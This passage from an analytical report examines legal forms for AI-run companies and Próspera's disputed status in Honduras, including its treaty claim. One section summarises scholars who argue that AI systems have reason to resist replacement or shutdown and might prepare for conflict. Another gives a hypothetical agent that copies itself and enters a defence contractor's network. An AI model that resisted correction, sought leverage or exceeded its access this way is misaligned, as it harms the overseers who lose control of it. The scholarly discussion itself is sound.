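The protection may be weaker than it looks. According to Jenkins, the law professor Ann Lipton questions whether an AIC would shield its owner. Jenkins does not give Lipton's reasons, but a familiar argument is that limited liability covers the company's debts, not the owner's own carelessness. If an owner puts an untested system in charge of delivery robots and one of them injures a pedestrian, the pedestrian can sue the owner for that decision. This would help victims but make the AIC harder to sell as a shield. Jenkins worries instead that the shield would protect people who don't deserve it, and asks why anyone would want to protect the owners of Skynet, the hostile AI in the *Terminator*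 films. The Next Web's *Delaware wants to give AI agents their own legal identity* makes a similar complaint, that the shield favours systems whose behaviour nobody can fully predict.

The historian Yuval Noah Harari objects to more than the liability rules. In his Financial Times article, he warned that legal status would give non-human agents access to financial, economic and political systems. An AI-run company can hire lawyers, buy a newspaper and lobby a minister without any human wanting it to. This is a serious objection to ownerless firms. It is weaker against companies that humans own, because the owners can dismiss the AI system, although inattentive owners may not notice that they should.

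Harari also objected to Milei's comparison of the plan to the founding of the Dutch East India Company in 1602, an early success for limited liability. He replied that the company burned down the port of Jayakarta in 1619 and then ruled the region as a private empire. This is a good retort, but it doesn't quite support Harari's argument, because the company had human directors and shareholders throughout. Human owners are evidently not much of a safeguard when a company operates far from any government that could restrain it.

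Mustafa Suleyman, who runs Microsoft's AI division, wrote that AI agents deserve no more legal standing than a laptop. This is an argument against calling an AI system a person, as some supporters and headlines do. It is weaker against the Argentine and Delaware texts, under which the company is the legal person, because a company may own a laptop and follow the recommendations of a program on it.

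Both plans are also ways to compete for business, much as LoPucki predicted. Milei wants AI-run firms to come to Buenos Aires, and the Delaware plan is meant to keep them onshore. So far, this competition has not produced a company that needs no people. Argentina's government made concessions within three months, after senators and invited experts asked who would pay for a disaster. The Next Web contrasts Argentina with governments that are tightening their rules, but the European Commission withdrew its proposed directive on AI liability in October 2025 for lack of agreement.

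A national legislature has to answer to residents whom AI-run companies might harm, but Próspera's council has few residents, and most people who deal with an online company from the zone live elsewhere. A small zone could therefore keep the most permissive rule after larger places had dropped it, if its host state allowed it.

### The A-corp

Arbel and colleagues propose an "A-corp", which would keep the company form but is intended to fix its accountability problems. They begin with a story set in 2030, in which a man lets an AI agent improve his internet connection. The agent makes seventeen copies of itself and consults several other companies' systems, and the man's home network ends up using a defence contractor's network. When the FBI arrives, nobody can tell which AI was responsible, and some of the AIs that might have been no longer exist.

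Arbel and colleagues divide the problem of identifying AIs into two parts. "Thin" identity means connecting an AI's action to a human. "Thick" identity means telling AI agents apart, so that the one that misbehaved can be penalized.

The A-corp addresses thin identity through its recorded owners and digital certificate. The owners give the certificate to an AI manager, which can pass limited permissions to other AI systems. A purchasing agent, for example, might be allowed to spend up to $500 per order. An order without the certificate does not bind the company. If a certified action causes harm, the victim can trace it to the owners, who are responsible if they could reasonably have prevented the harm.

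Certificates work well for contracts, because a seller can refuse an order that lacks one. They work less well for preventing harm, because an agent breaking into a network has no reason to present one. Arbel and colleagues accept that voluntary adoption will not be enough and consider making the form compulsory. A country that did so would have to apply the rule to every firm doing business there, or firms could avoid it by registering in a zone that did not require the form.

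The A-corp proposal relies on money to solve the problem of thick identity. An AI agent needs resources to pursue its goals, and the A-corp would hold them. The system in control would therefore share the certificate only with systems that have the same goals, since any others would spend the money on something else. Over time, each A-corp should come to act like a single agent that tries to avoid fines. Some critics say that the threat of prosecution means nothing to an algorithm. The reply is that a fine would deter an algorithm that doesn't fear prison, if it would stop the algorithm from achieving its goals.

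This half of the proposal is more speculative because it assumes that AI systems will have fairly stable goals and will still need the money later. A system with one task to finish loses nothing if the company goes bankrupt the next day. The ownership rule also has a weak point, because somebody like Ana could put her name on the public record for $5,000.

The A-corp would only partly answer Harari's objection, because a person would always be traceable but not always liable. It answers Suleyman's objection better, because the argument for it does not depend on AI systems being conscious or deserving anything.

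Salib and Goldstein, two of the three scholars behind the A-corp, go further in *AI Rights for Human Safety*. To make humans safer, they want human-level AI systems themselves to be able to make contracts, hold property and sue for injuries. Under present law, the company that builds an AI system owns it and can switch it off. A system whose goals overlap 40 percent with its owner's is worth less to the owner than a replacement whose goals overlap 80 percent, so the owner has reason to replace it and the system has reason to resist. Each side does best by attacking first, even though both would be better off at peace.

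Small bargains between people and AI systems might help keep the peace. People could offer computing power in exchange for medical research, for example. If both sides expected many more such deals, each would lose a great deal by destroying the other. A broad promise of peace would not help, because after a breach there would be nobody left to sue. Small bargains work only if the AI system can keep what it earns. An ownerless firm would let it do so, but an A-corp does not, because its human owners could take the money.

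This is the best argument for letting ownerless firms exist, and it has little to do with attracting business to a registry. It depends on humans still having something worth buying. Salib and Goldstein think humans will for longer than many people expect, because even very capable systems would gain by leaving lower-value work to them. The argument also depends on the AI system preferring trade to conflict. A system that expected to win a conflict in a few years could use the same property rights to prepare for it.

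### How the forms compare

The table sets Próspera's LLC beside the alternatives.

| Form | Human owner required? | Human manager required? | Who answers for debts? | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Próspera LLC | Apparently, through the beneficial-ownership check | No published requirement | The company, and its insurer where it has cover | In use, though Hondurans dispute the zone's legal basis |
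| Wyoming DAO LLC | No; a member can be another entity | No; software can do part of the managing | The company | In force since 2021 |
| Argentine automated company | No, according to Milei, but companies must disclose beneficial owners | Not in the original text; the August change would add a responsible person, who could be a legal entity | The company; the responsible person's share is undecided | Proposed; still a bill in late September 2026 |
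| Argentine DAO | Not clearly, but the company must identify its members | Yes | The company; the promoter until registration; administrators for their own misconduct | Proposed, in the same bill |
| Delaware AIC | No; the single member can be another entity | No | The company; the member too after underfunding, fraud or a wilful breach of the law | Proposed; bill expected in 2027 |
| A-corp | Yes | No | The company; the owners for harm they could reasonably have prevented | Academic proposal |

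## What happened to Próspera after Honduras repealed the law?

Próspera can keep its permissive company rules only as long as Honduras allows it to, and parts of the Honduran state disagree about whether it should. Congress repealed the ZEDE statute in 2022 but never finished removing the zones from the Constitution. In 2024 the Supreme Court struck down the whole regime, retroactively to 2013. Próspera ZEDE denies that either the repeal or the ruling applies to it, and has kept registering companies, adding land and writing rules.

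### Two decrees, one of them unfinished

Xiomara Castro, who had promised to abolish the zones, became president on 27 January 2022. CAMP, the committee that oversaw the zones, chose Jorge Colindres as the new Technical Secretary, and Próspera ZEDE dates his appointment to 28 January. His predecessor's seven-year term would have ended in August 2025, while Castro was still in office. A full term for Colindres runs until January 2029, so whatever CAMP's reasons, the change meant that the post would not fall vacant under her government.

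In April, Congress passed two decrees. Decree 32-2022, which the official gazette, La Gaceta (2022), printed on 21 April, would delete the zones from the Constitution. Decree 33-2022, printed five days later, repealed the statute. Both passed unanimously, according to a statement from Congress's Permanent Commission that Radio América reported. A unanimous vote exceeds the two-thirds majority required by article 329, which was supposed to make repeal difficult.

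The two decrees rest on the same argument. Article 374 of the Constitution forbids amending certain articles, including those on the form of government and the national territory. Hondurans call these the *artículos pétreos*, the articles set in stone. Congress argued, in the text printed in La Gaceta, that its predecessors had broken this ban in 2013 and that an amendment ranks below the original Constitution. If the 2013 amendments were invalid, there was nothing to repeal, but Congress still used the ordinary procedure for changing the Constitution, which takes two votes.

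Castro signed the decrees and told Hondurans "mission accomplished", as Suyapa Medios' *La presidenta Xiomara Castro sanciona decretos que ponen fin a las ZEDE* (2022) records. The statute was repealed, but changing the Constitution required a second vote in the next annual session. Ordinary sessions run from late January to the end of October. In 2013, Congress first voted for the zones two days before a new session opened, so it could ratify the amendments within a week. In 2022 it voted in April, so the second vote had to wait until the following year.

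The 2023 session closed on 31 October without that vote, leaving Decree 32 unratified, according to Deloitte's *Validity of the Employment and Economic Development Zones (ZEDE) in Honduras* (2024). Castro's party held 50 of the 128 seats, so it could not reach two-thirds alone. The ICSID tribunal describes Decree 33 as "repealing" the ZEDE law, but Decree 32 only as "seeking to remove" the constitutional provisions. The Permanent Commission has insisted that the zones are gone anyway, but removing the provisions required a second vote even though the first was unanimous.

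At the end of 2023, Honduras had no ZEDE statute, but its Constitution still allowed zones with their own courts. A later Congress could have passed a new statute without amending the Constitution.

Próspera also had a respectable case under Honduran law after the repeal. Article 96 of the Constitution forbids retroactive laws, and the repealed law had provided for a transition of at least ten years. Writing for investors in February 2024, Deloitte concluded that article 96 and Honduras's investment treaties still protected at least one existing zone. Within two weeks of the repeal, Honduras Próspera (2022) had made a similar argument, saying that it had relied on specific guarantees of legal stability and would stay.

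### The Supreme Court goes back to 2013

The Supreme Court then finished what Congress had left undone, and went further. The case number, 0738-2021, suggests that the challenge dates from 2021, when the law was still in force. The five judges of the Constitutional Chamber reportedly voted three to two against the zones. Próspera's *Honduran Supreme Court to Decide between Vindicating the Rule of Law* points out that a split ruling has no legal effect unless the full court adopts it.

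The full court adopted the ruling on 20 September 2024. It declared both the 2013 amendments and the statute unconstitutional, according to Deloitte. LatinNews' *Honduras’ top court strikes down Zedes* (2024) reports that a majority of the 15-member court supported the ruling but gives no tally. Próspera ZEDE says five justices dissented, which would mean at most ten voted for it.

The court accepted the argument that Congress had made two years earlier. It held that the amendments and the statute violated articles of the constitution that cannot be amended, as Criterio.hn's *Honduras* (2024) explains. On this view, a constitutional amendment can itself be unconstitutional, however large the majority that passed it. But the same court, with different judges, had upheld the same amendments and statute ten years earlier, in 2014. CAMP certified Próspera three years after that first ruling.

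The court still had something to decide even though Congress had already repealed the statute. The amendments were still in the Constitution because Congress had not ratified their removal. The case for striking down the statute was weaker, but a repealed law can go on having effects, and this one promised investors at least ten more years. The legal scholar Joaquín Mejía Rivera devotes part of a chapter in Criterio.hn's *Dialogos constitucionales* (2026) to whether a court should strike down a statute that has already been repealed.

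When the court struck down the law in September 2024, the judiciary announced that the decrees were void "with retroactive effects", in a post that Centroamérica360 quotes. Lawyers call such a ruling *ex tunc*, Latin for "from then", and it means that in law the ZEDE regime never existed. This matters most to anyone who did business in the zone, because everything the zone did before the ruling would have stood if the court had struck the law down only from that day.

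Taken literally, this would mean that CAMP had no power to certify Próspera in 2017 or to appoint a Technical Secretary in 2018. The secretary would then have had no power to enact the 2019 statute on company registration, so the registrar would have had no power to form companies. Suppose two partners formed a company in the zone in 2021, rented a shop through it and paid tax to Próspera for three years. If the company never existed, the landlord might claim unpaid rent from the partners personally, and the Honduran tax office might ask for tax for those years.

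Courts are often reluctant to apply a ruling retroactively to that extent, because it punishes people who relied on the law as it stood. The Supreme Court seems to have recognized the problem. Its spokesman, Melvin Duarte, said the ruling barred new zones and implied that the existing ones were illegal, but that the court would have to publish an "explanatory addendum" on how to deal with them (Stabroek News, *Honduras top court declares self-governing ZEDE zones unconstitutional*, 2024). The ruling therefore removed Próspera's legal basis but did not specify how or when to close it.

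### Why Próspera says the ruling does not bind it

Próspera ZEDE replied on 6 November 2024 with *Honduran Supreme Court’s ZEDE Ruling Threatens Livelihoods of Thousands of Honduran Families*, which called the ruling "inapplicable" to its workers, residents and entrepreneurs. On its official website, Próspera ZEDE still says that it has the same rights and authorities as before, and gives several grounds.

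The most useful of these is article 94 of Honduras's Law on Constitutional Justice. Colindres, who called the judgment political, told Radio América that under this article a ruling of unconstitutionality does not affect "consolidated legal situations", such as contracts and licences already granted. The article should help the two partners with the shop, since they formed their company and paid their taxes years before the ruling.

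The article gives much less protection to the zone's future. A power to make laws for decades is not a settled transaction, and Próspera ZEDE reads the article very broadly when it says the ruling will not affect the zone at all. A company that an AI agent helps to register in 2026 can hardly claim that its position was settled before September 2024.

Próspera also relies on article 96 and on what it calls a settled doctrine of "acquired rights", which protects businesses from retroactive changes in the law. This is a good argument against the 2022 decrees, because Congress was changing the law, but a weaker one against the court's ruling that the Constitution had always forbidden the zones. According to Próspera ZEDE, the five dissenting justices considered a retroactive ruling null and void, which shows that the point is arguable in Honduras even though they were outvoted.

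The remaining grounds are the stability agreement with the developer and the guarantees that Próspera derives from CAFTA-DR and the treaty with Kuwait. A treaty may entitle a foreign investor to damages, but it does not by itself keep a local registry lawful. The stability agreement is weak because the Technical Secretary signed it, and if the ruling is right, that office never lawfully existed. Próspera can fairly object that Honduras should not escape a promise by abolishing the office that made it, but this objection does not give the office any power today.

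The developer is much more cautious with its customers. Próspera's *Legal Stability Disclosure and Disclaimer* (2024) repeats the position that the decrees cannot lawfully apply to the zone before January 2064. But it also warns of expropriation, violence, property damage and adverse court decisions, and acknowledges that Honduran officials and agencies have acted as if the decrees and the ruling do apply. It says that anyone who keeps relying on the zone's stability makes a "knowing and voluntary assumption of all risks of loss", and that the instability may excuse parties from contracts that depend on the zone's legal stability.

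The disclaimer moves the risk onto the residents, because it offers no remedy against the developer if the fifty-year guarantee of legal stability implied by the press statement fails. Lawyers write disclaimers for the worst case, so this one does not prove that the developer expects to lose.

### A friendlier president

Nasry Asfura of the National Party took office in late January 2026, according to LatinNews' *Honduras rejoins WB investment dispute panel* (2026). His party also governed when Congress created the zones in 2013, but the court's ruling makes restoring them difficult. A new statute would have no valid constitutional article to support it, and a new amendment would conflict with the same unamendable articles. Unless the court reverses itself, as it did between 2014 and 2024, a sympathetic government can tolerate Próspera or reach an agreement with it, but cannot easily make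 it lawful again in its old form.

The July 2026 agreement between the minister for economic development and Colindres looks like an attempt to tolerate Próspera. On the day they signed it, Honduras deposited its ratification of the ICSID Convention (ICSID, 2026), which it had left during its dispute with Próspera.

Neither side seems to have published the text of the agreement, and what is publicly known about it comes mostly from a hostile editorial by Pineda. According to the editorial, Próspera's work as a go-between would include promoting investment in energy, tourism, property, creative industries and data centres. Pineda concludes that Próspera will represent Honduras in economic matters, but this goes further than the terms the editorial describes. A chamber of commerce might also bring investors to a ministry, but doing so would not give it the power to tax them or register their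 companies.

Who signed the agreement may matter more than its terms. Unlike a chamber of commerce, the office of Technical Secretary owes its existence to a law that the Supreme Court has declared void. By signing with Colindres as Technical Secretary, the minister treated that office as real. Someone soon accused Colindres of pretending to hold public office, and he could cite the minister's signature in his defense.

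### The "civil prosecutor"

In September 2026 Próspera swore in Alberto Hernández Franks as its *fiscal civil*, or civil prosecutor. The ZEDE law had required each zone to set up its own prosecutors, so Próspera could say it was carrying out a legal duty. But to anyone who accepts the ruling, a private development was appointing someone to one of the most sensitive offices of the state.

Aspra, the state attorney, took the second view. *PGR no descarta acudir a tribunales por nombramiento de fiscal en ZEDE* (Lopez, 2026) reports that his office had at first considered talks with Próspera to settle their legal conflict. Aspra said that recent events had led the state to look at other options, though he thought an understanding was still possible. Within days, his office filed a criminal complaint against Colindres and Hernández Franks for treason and usurping public functions.

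As Quintero explains, Aspra relies on the retroactive effect of the 2024 ruling to argue that no act or appointment made under the ZEDE regime is valid in Honduras. His office promised to send prosecutors the judgment, social media posts and public statements about the new position, and asked for urgent steps to preserve evidence. The state attorney represents Honduras in legal disputes, but the public prosecutor's office, the *Ministerio Público*, decides on criminal charges.

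Article 94 is of little help to the two men, because they would have to show that a position was already settled in 2024, and the swearing-in took place two years later. If the ruling applies to Próspera, the accusation of usurping public functions therefore fits the facts fairly well. They could still argue that they sincerely believed the ruling did not apply, and point to a minister who had dealt with Colindres as an official in July.

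Treason is a far graver accusation, and it has a political history in Honduras. Tercera Información's *Honduras* (2026) reports that during the fight over the first charter-city law, a lawyers' association accused President Porfirio Lobo, the head of Congress and 126 deputies of treason. The day before the 2024 ruling, Próspera (2024) warned that a retroactive judgment would make it possible to persecute politicians for having voted for the zones. Aspra's complaint differs somewhat from that prediction because it names current zone officials, for something they did after the judgment.

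Próspera then called for talks on 22 September. El Heraldo reported that it also invited other public institutions and groups from Honduran society. Otherwise, the proposal resembled what Aspra said he had considered before the swearing-in.

No charges, dismissal or formal talks seem to have become public by early December. Opposition outside the government continued. In late October, Tercera Información, which is hostile to the zones, reported that popular movements were mobilising against what it called a renewed offensive to privatise parts of the country. Pineda's editorial against the July agreement appeared on 27 November.

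### What kept operating

By Próspera's own counts, the zone has grown since the ruling. The first column below dates from August 2024, a month before the court voted, and the second comes from Brimen's website.

| | August 2024 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Physical residents | 79 | 255 |
| E-residents, including the free limited kind | 1,714 | 2,144 |
| Registered companies and other entities | 230 | 483 |

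The categories may not match exactly, because the 2024 figure for residents covers only those who live there full-time, and Brimen may count e-residents differently. But the number of companies more than doubled while, on the court's reading, the registry did not exist under Honduran law. The founders may doubt that anybody will enforce the ruling. They may also not care much, because losing a company that costs a few hundred dollars a year is a small loss.

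Investment in buildings and equipment would be better evidence of confidence. In November 2024, Próspera ZEDE said it had attracted over $150 million and created more than 3,000 jobs across the Bay Islands and the Atlantic coast. The statement doesn't separate permanent jobs from temporary ones such as construction, or jobs inside the zone from jobs nearby. Próspera had 230 registered entities at the time, so the total works out to about 13 jobs each, which seems high for a registry with many online businesses. Most of the workers must also live outside the zone, since it had only 79 full-time residents. The jobs figure may be right, but it comes from a statement meant to show how much damage the court had done.

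The developer advertises a 2026 expansion on the mainland, in La Ceiba, for manufacturers who want to be close to the American market, in Próspera's *The Next Generation Nearshoring Hub*. On Roatán, it agreed in July to work with a subsidiary of the German company Merck KGaA on biotechnology projects, according to La Prensa's *Próspera firma alianza con empresa alemana y anuncia proyectos de innovación* (2026). The partners want to make advanced technology, scientific knowledge and international networks more accessible, according to Estrategia & Negocios' *Próspera y Merck impulsan alianza biotecnológica en Honduras* (2026). A partnership with these aims links the zone to a well-known company but does not necessarily require Merck to invest much there.

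Próspera's plans for AI agents also date from this period, when the zone's legal basis was already in dispute. The Prosperity Press' *May in Próspera* (2026) describes a town hall with a live demonstration of the keys that let agents use the registry. According to the zone's newsletter, Próspera was "exploring" a sandbox, a trial scheme in which agents could form companies, pay taxes and eventually acquire an "increasing degree of legal personality". That goes beyond the help with paperwork it offers now. But any legal personality the zone granted an agent would rest on powers that the Supreme Court says it never had.

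The zone's government has also kept working. Próspera ZEDE appears to list its official publications with the newest first. Their titles include a new tax statute, apparently issued after its reply to the ruling, the forced liquidation of a bank called Seshat, and the appointment of a deputy company registrar. On 2 February 2026, days after Asfura took office, the zone's service provider extended an assistant manager's appointment indefinitely (Próspera ZEDE (2026)). Three resolutions adding properties to the zone and one authorising a customs and port authority appear above that extension in the list. If the order is right, Próspera adopted them under the new president.

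New statutes still have to go to CAMP for review, but the law that created CAMP has been repealed. Próspera ZEDE still describes the committee as overseeing the zones, but it is unclear whether it has any members. If nobody has received the texts, the new statutes may be defective under the zone's own rules, regardless of what Honduran judges decide. Whether CAMP has members will also matter when Colindres's term ends, because the committee is supposed to appoint the next Technical Secretary.

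### Void in law, open in practice

In Honduran constitutional law, Próspera ZEDE is void. The full Supreme Court has final authority over what the Constitution allows, and Próspera's stronger counter-arguments apply to what people did before the ruling, not to a continuing right to govern. The zone survives because nobody has closed it. The court left the practical questions to an addendum, the economic ministry has found the zone useful, and the state attorney has so far acted against two officials instead of the registry or the land. A pending claim for billions of dollars may also make the government wary of a dramatic closure.

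As a result, the legal status of a company in the zone depends on whether the zone's arbitrators or an ordinary Honduran court hears the case. Suppose an LLC that registered in Próspera in 2026 owes $20,000 to a supplier in Tegucigalpa, the Honduran capital. The zone's arbitrators would treat the LLC as a valid company and order it to pay. An ordinary Honduran judge who followed the 2024 ruling would probably conclude that the LLC did not exist, and would have to decide whether the person who placed the order owes the money instead.

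## What is the $10.8 billion treaty claim, and where does it stand?

The $10.8 billion figure comes from the request for arbitration that Honduras Próspera Inc. filed in December 2022, which put its possible losses as high as $10.775 billion. The company and two affiliates now ask for $1.63 billion, plus $1 million for threats and damage to their reputation, according to their October 2025 memorial, the full statement of their case. A headline in El Mostrador still gave $10.7 billion in June 2026. The tribunal has not decided whether Honduras broke the treaty, but it has rejected Honduras's first objection and refused to hear six others separately.

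### How a company can sue a country

A company that objects to a new law normally has to go to the courts of the country that passed it. Investor-state arbitration lets foreign investors covered by a treaty take the state to a private tribunal instead. The tribunal, usually made up of three arbitrators, can order the state to pay damages. Governments agree to this because it reassures investors who distrust the local judges. Critics usually complain that it makes governments pay for doing what voters elected them to do.

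CAFTA-DR lets American investors take Honduras to arbitration, and three American companies are doing so in ICSID case ARB/23/2. The main claimant is Honduras Próspera Inc., a Delaware company. St. John's Bay Development Company, also from Delaware, develops and manages its property. The third claimant, the Próspera Arbitration Center, asks only for its right to remain the zone's default arbitrator and seeks no money.

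The companies complain about the 2022 repeal decrees, the Supreme Court's 2024 ruling and several smaller acts. They allege that the tax authority failed to process tax numbers for companies formed in the zone, that the commercial registry would not record Honduran companies' minutes if the minutes mentioned transactions there, and that some customs officials refused to recognise the zone's own customs authority. The memorial also describes police forcing their way onto company property and officials calling the investors criminals.

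The smaller acts could matter more than their cost suggests. A legislature can have respectable reasons for repealing a law, but an office that stops answering letters is much harder to defend. Honduras also cannot escape the complaint about the 2024 ruling by saying that its judges are independent, because a state is responsible under international law for its courts as well as its government.

### Five legal grounds

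| Ground | The claimants' argument | The main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Fair and equitable treatment (CAFTA-DR, article 10.5) | Honduras led them to expect at least 50 years of stable law, then acted arbitrarily and harassed them | The treaty promises only a minimum standard of treatment |
| Most-favoured-nation treatment (article 10.4) | Honduras promised Kuwaiti investors 50 years, so it owes Americans the same | Honduras repealed the law for everyone, Kuwaitis included |
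| Expropriation (article 10.7) | If their rights no longer exist, Honduras took them without paying | They say the rights still exist, and the zone is still open |
| Breach of the 2021 stability agreement | Honduras promised to keep the law as it was | The zone's Technical Secretary signed it, and Honduras denies being bound |
| Breach of the zone's charter | The charter was an official authorisation to invest | The Supreme Court has since voided the regime under which CAMP approved it |

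Most of the case depends on the first ground. States usually argue that a minimum standard forbids only outrageous conduct, such as a sham trial. Investors argue that it also forbids a state to break a specific promise after an investor has spent money relying on it. If the tribunal takes the states' view, the repeal will be hard to condemn because it followed an election and passed unanimously, and the claimants will need to rely on their evidence of harassment. If it takes the investors' view, the claimants have a substantial argument.

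The Kuwaiti argument is weaker. Under CAFTA-DR, the comparison is between investors "in like circumstances", so Honduras can ask the claimants to name a Kuwaiti investor who kept a zone after 2022. The claimants can answer that the promise to Kuwaiti investors was itself the better treatment, whether or not any of them used it.

The claimants plead expropriation only as a fallback, in case Honduras says that their rights have ended. They could hardly make it their main claim, since Próspera ZEDE still insists that it operates lawfully. But this is hard to reconcile with how they calculate their damages, on the assumption that only the land and buildings still have value.

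### Could an investor rely on a law like this?

The claimants' best argument is that the company applied for its zone only after a constitutional amendment and a favourable Supreme Court ruling, which is about as much reassurance as an investor can expect. Honduras had also sought investors through an August 2013 decree that, according to the Honduras Próspera request, designated the zones a "State priority" and created a programme to promote them abroad. International law also doesn't let a state use its own constitution to excuse breaking a treaty, so even if the 2024 ruling is right about Honduran law, Honduras may owe compensation for inviting people to invest under an invalid regime.

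Honduras can reply that any careful investor knew the charter-city regime was fragile. The Supreme Court had struck down the first charter-city law, and it upheld the second only after Congress had removed most of the judges who ruled against the first. When the company amended its stability agreement in 2021, the next president was already campaigning to abolish the zones.

Anyone who read the statute could also see from its ten-year transition period that the law could end. This weakens the company's claim that it expected fifty years, but it does little to defend Honduras against a claim for the first ten, because Honduras repealed the statute with immediate effect and didn't say what would happen to existing zones.

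The fate of the first law is therefore a better reason to reduce the claim than to dismiss it. The company took a risk on how long the regime would last, but it could still reasonably expect Honduras to honour the transition period in its own statute, or to pay for ending it early.

### From $10.8 billion to $1.63 billion

Two experts from the consultancy BRG calculated the damages for the claimants. They estimated what the business would have been worth in September 2025 if Honduras had kept its promises, and subtracted what it was actually worth.

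The experts calculated the first number with a discounted cash flow analysis, the standard way to value a business by its future income. They forecast the income for each year, then discounted it by 9.37 percent a year because future income takes time to arrive and may not arrive at all. At that rate, a dollar of income in 2049 counts for about 12 cents in 2025.

The income has two sources. One is a share of the zone's taxes and fees, which goes to the General Service Provider, whose business the memorial treats as the claimants' own. The other is the sale of buildings, land and development rights. The forecasts start from a financial plan that the company drew up in March 2020, with four versions of how the zone might look in 2049:

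| Scenario | Acres in 2049 | Residents in 2049 | Value in September 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conservative | 978 | 80,047 | $1.4 billion |
| Expected | 4,058 | 332,111 | $4.7 billion |
| Optimistic | 10,058 | 823,145 | $9.9 billion |
| Full upside | 30,058 | 1,646,939 | $26.4 billion |

The four values average $10.6 billion, close to the amount in the 2022 request. This simple average gives a city of 1.6 million people the same weight as a town of 80,000. Without the full-upside scenario, the average falls to $5.3 billion.

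The memorial presents the $10.6 billion as the value of the plan and asks for much less. For the damages, the experts assumed a smaller project in three phases and gave each phase a chance of success:

| Phase | Planned size | Value if it succeeds | Chance of success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Próspera City, Roatán | 750 acres, 60,000 residents | $1.1 billion | 69.8% |
| La Ceiba port and industrial park | 385 acres, 25,000 residents | $296.8 million | 69.8% |
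| Further expansion on Roatán, from 2029 | 2,865 acres | $1.3 billion | 48.7% |

If every phase succeeded, the business would be worth $2.7 billion. Multiplying each phase's value by its chance of success gives about $1.6 billion. The experts then allowed for the chance that the project would fail and the claimants would sell their land and buildings for $354.3 million, which raised the expected value to $1.69 billion. Subtracting $63.7 million for what the claimants have now left $1.63 billion.

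The claimants say they have invested more than $166.3 million. They are asking for almost $10 for every dollar they put in, down from about $65 when they sought $10.8 billion in 2022. Most of the claim is for profits that the zone had not yet earned.

Honduras's economy produced roughly $37 billion in 2024, and its 2025 public budget, including state agencies and companies, was roughly $17 billion. The original $10.8 billion claim equaled about 29 percent of that output and nearly two-thirds of the budget. The present claim equals about 4 percent of the output and a tenth of the budget. Honduras could survive paying that, though it would be a very large bill for a poor country.

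### How much of the forecast is believable?

Próspera has 255 physical residents by its own latest count, and the first phase alone assumes 60,000. The claimants can fairly say that the repeal stopped the zone from growing, but that leaves the tribunal with almost no growth record from which to judge the forecast.

The chances of success are the weakest part of the calculation. The experts took them from US government data on five-year survival rates for firms that manage other companies and firms that rent out property. After adjusting for owners who closed voluntarily, they put the rate at about 70 percent. But a property company can survive for five years by collecting rent on one building, while Próspera would have to attract 60,000 people to an island. If each stage had a 20 percent chance of success, the same calculation would reduce the claim to roughly $550 million.

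The experts checked the plan's assumptions about income and population density against Shenzhen, Singapore, Hong Kong, Dubai's financial centre and two privately managed developments in China. They chose these places for their similar rules or management, but most are famous successes. A fair comparison would include some of the many zones that failed to develop.

They also halved the risk premium, the extra return that investors demand for operating in Honduras, arguing that a zone with its own institutions is largely insulated from the country's problems. Honduras will presumably respond that the zone turned out not to be insulated. The claimants can answer that the valuation has to leave out the breach they are claiming for. That is correct, but a buyer in 2021 would still have worried about a future government. With the full premium, a dollar of income in 2049 would count for about 7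 cents instead of 12.

In their accounts for March 2025, the claimants value their property at $354.3 million, based on appraisals from February 2024, nearly two years after the repeal. But to calculate their losses, they value it at $65.4 million, the purchase price plus inflation. They explain that the higher figure is what the property is worth under the ZEDE regime, and the lower one what it is worth without the regime. Honduras can ask why they still used the higher figure in their accounts. If the property is worth $354.3 million today, the claim shrinks by almost $290 million.

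The date of valuation may hurt the claimants too. They asked for damages as of the date of the award, using September 2025 as a stand-in, because the business would have grown in the meantime. The tribunal would then have to consider what has happened since, including the agreement that a Honduran minister signed with the zone in July 2026. The claimants treat the service business as worthless under present conditions, which is harder to defend while the zone keeps adding companies and collecting fees.

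The fundraising record can also support either side. The memorial reports $14.5 million from an early round and $148.8 million from the next, which continued after Honduras turned against the zones. The claimants cite this as evidence that they could have financed the project. Honduras can argue that it shows investors were not much deterred, and that anyone who invested after April 2022 knew the risk. Brimen, the founder, says the dispute put his target of $500 million by 2025 out of reach.

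Tribunals have sometimes accepted long forecasts for projects that never opened. The memorial relies on *Tethyan v. Pakistan*, in which a mining company won $4.087 billion for a mine it had not built. But a copper mine's revenue is easier to forecast than Próspera's, because geologists can measure the ore and copper has a world price, while nobody can measure how many people would have moved to Roatán.

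The length of the guarantee also matters. If the tribunal decides that Honduras promised only ten years of protection after a repeal, the guarantee would end in April 2032, about three years after the last phase was due to begin. That phase accounts for about $630 million of the claim, and most of the income from the other two phases would also fall outside the guarantee.

A tribunal that distrusts the forecast can base damages on what the investors spent. The claimants argue in their memorial that they should recover at least that amount, $166.3 million. If the tribunal deducted the $63.7 million that they say they still have, they would receive about $103 million. Spending seems a more natural measure than the forecast for a project with a handful of buildings, assuming that Honduras is liable at all.

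### Did the claimants have to go to Honduran courts first?

The case moved slowly at first. Honduras appears not to have answered the companies' two letters in 2022. The tribunal was not complete until January 2024, and a failed attempt at disqualification then delayed the case until August. At the end of that month, Honduras objected that the claimants had never taken the dispute to Honduran courts.

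International law traditionally requires foreigners to exhaust local remedies before bringing an international claim. Under the ICSID Convention, the treaty behind the arbitration centre, this requirement applies only if a state says so. Honduras argued that it had done this in its 1988 decree approving the convention. The decree reprinted the whole convention, and a paragraph between the last article and the signatures requires investors to exhaust local remedies. There was no evidence that Honduras had notified ICSID of the requirement, and Honduras had not raised it in four earlier cases.

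The ICSID tribunal rejected the objection on 26 February 2025. It accepted that the decree's requirement to finish a local court case first was a valid condition, but held that Honduras had later given it up by joining CAFTA-DR. Under article 10.18 of that treaty, an investor can start an arbitration only after waiving the right to begin or continue local proceedings over the same measures. The tribunal reasoned that Honduras could not require investors both to finish a court case and to abandon it. The treaty came later than the decree, and the Honduran Constitution ranks treaties above ordinary laws.

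One objection is that an investor could lose in every Honduran court first and sign the waiver afterwards. The tribunal in *Loewen v. United States* reasoned similarly in 2003 about a nearly identical clause in the North American Free Trade Agreement. Most tribunals and scholars have disagreed with that reasoning, and the Próspera tribunal called *Loewen* unconvincing.

The tribunal's second reason was that going to the Honduran courts would have been futile. Three weeks after Honduras filed its objection, its Supreme Court, whose rulings cannot be appealed, struck down the ZEDE regime and endorsed the reasoning behind the repeal. At the hearing, Honduras argued that the tribunal should consider only the situation in December 2022, when the claimants filed their case. The tribunal replied that it could consider everything known when it made its decision. It added that the result would have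 been the same in 2022, because the challenge that eventually succeeded was already before the Supreme Court.

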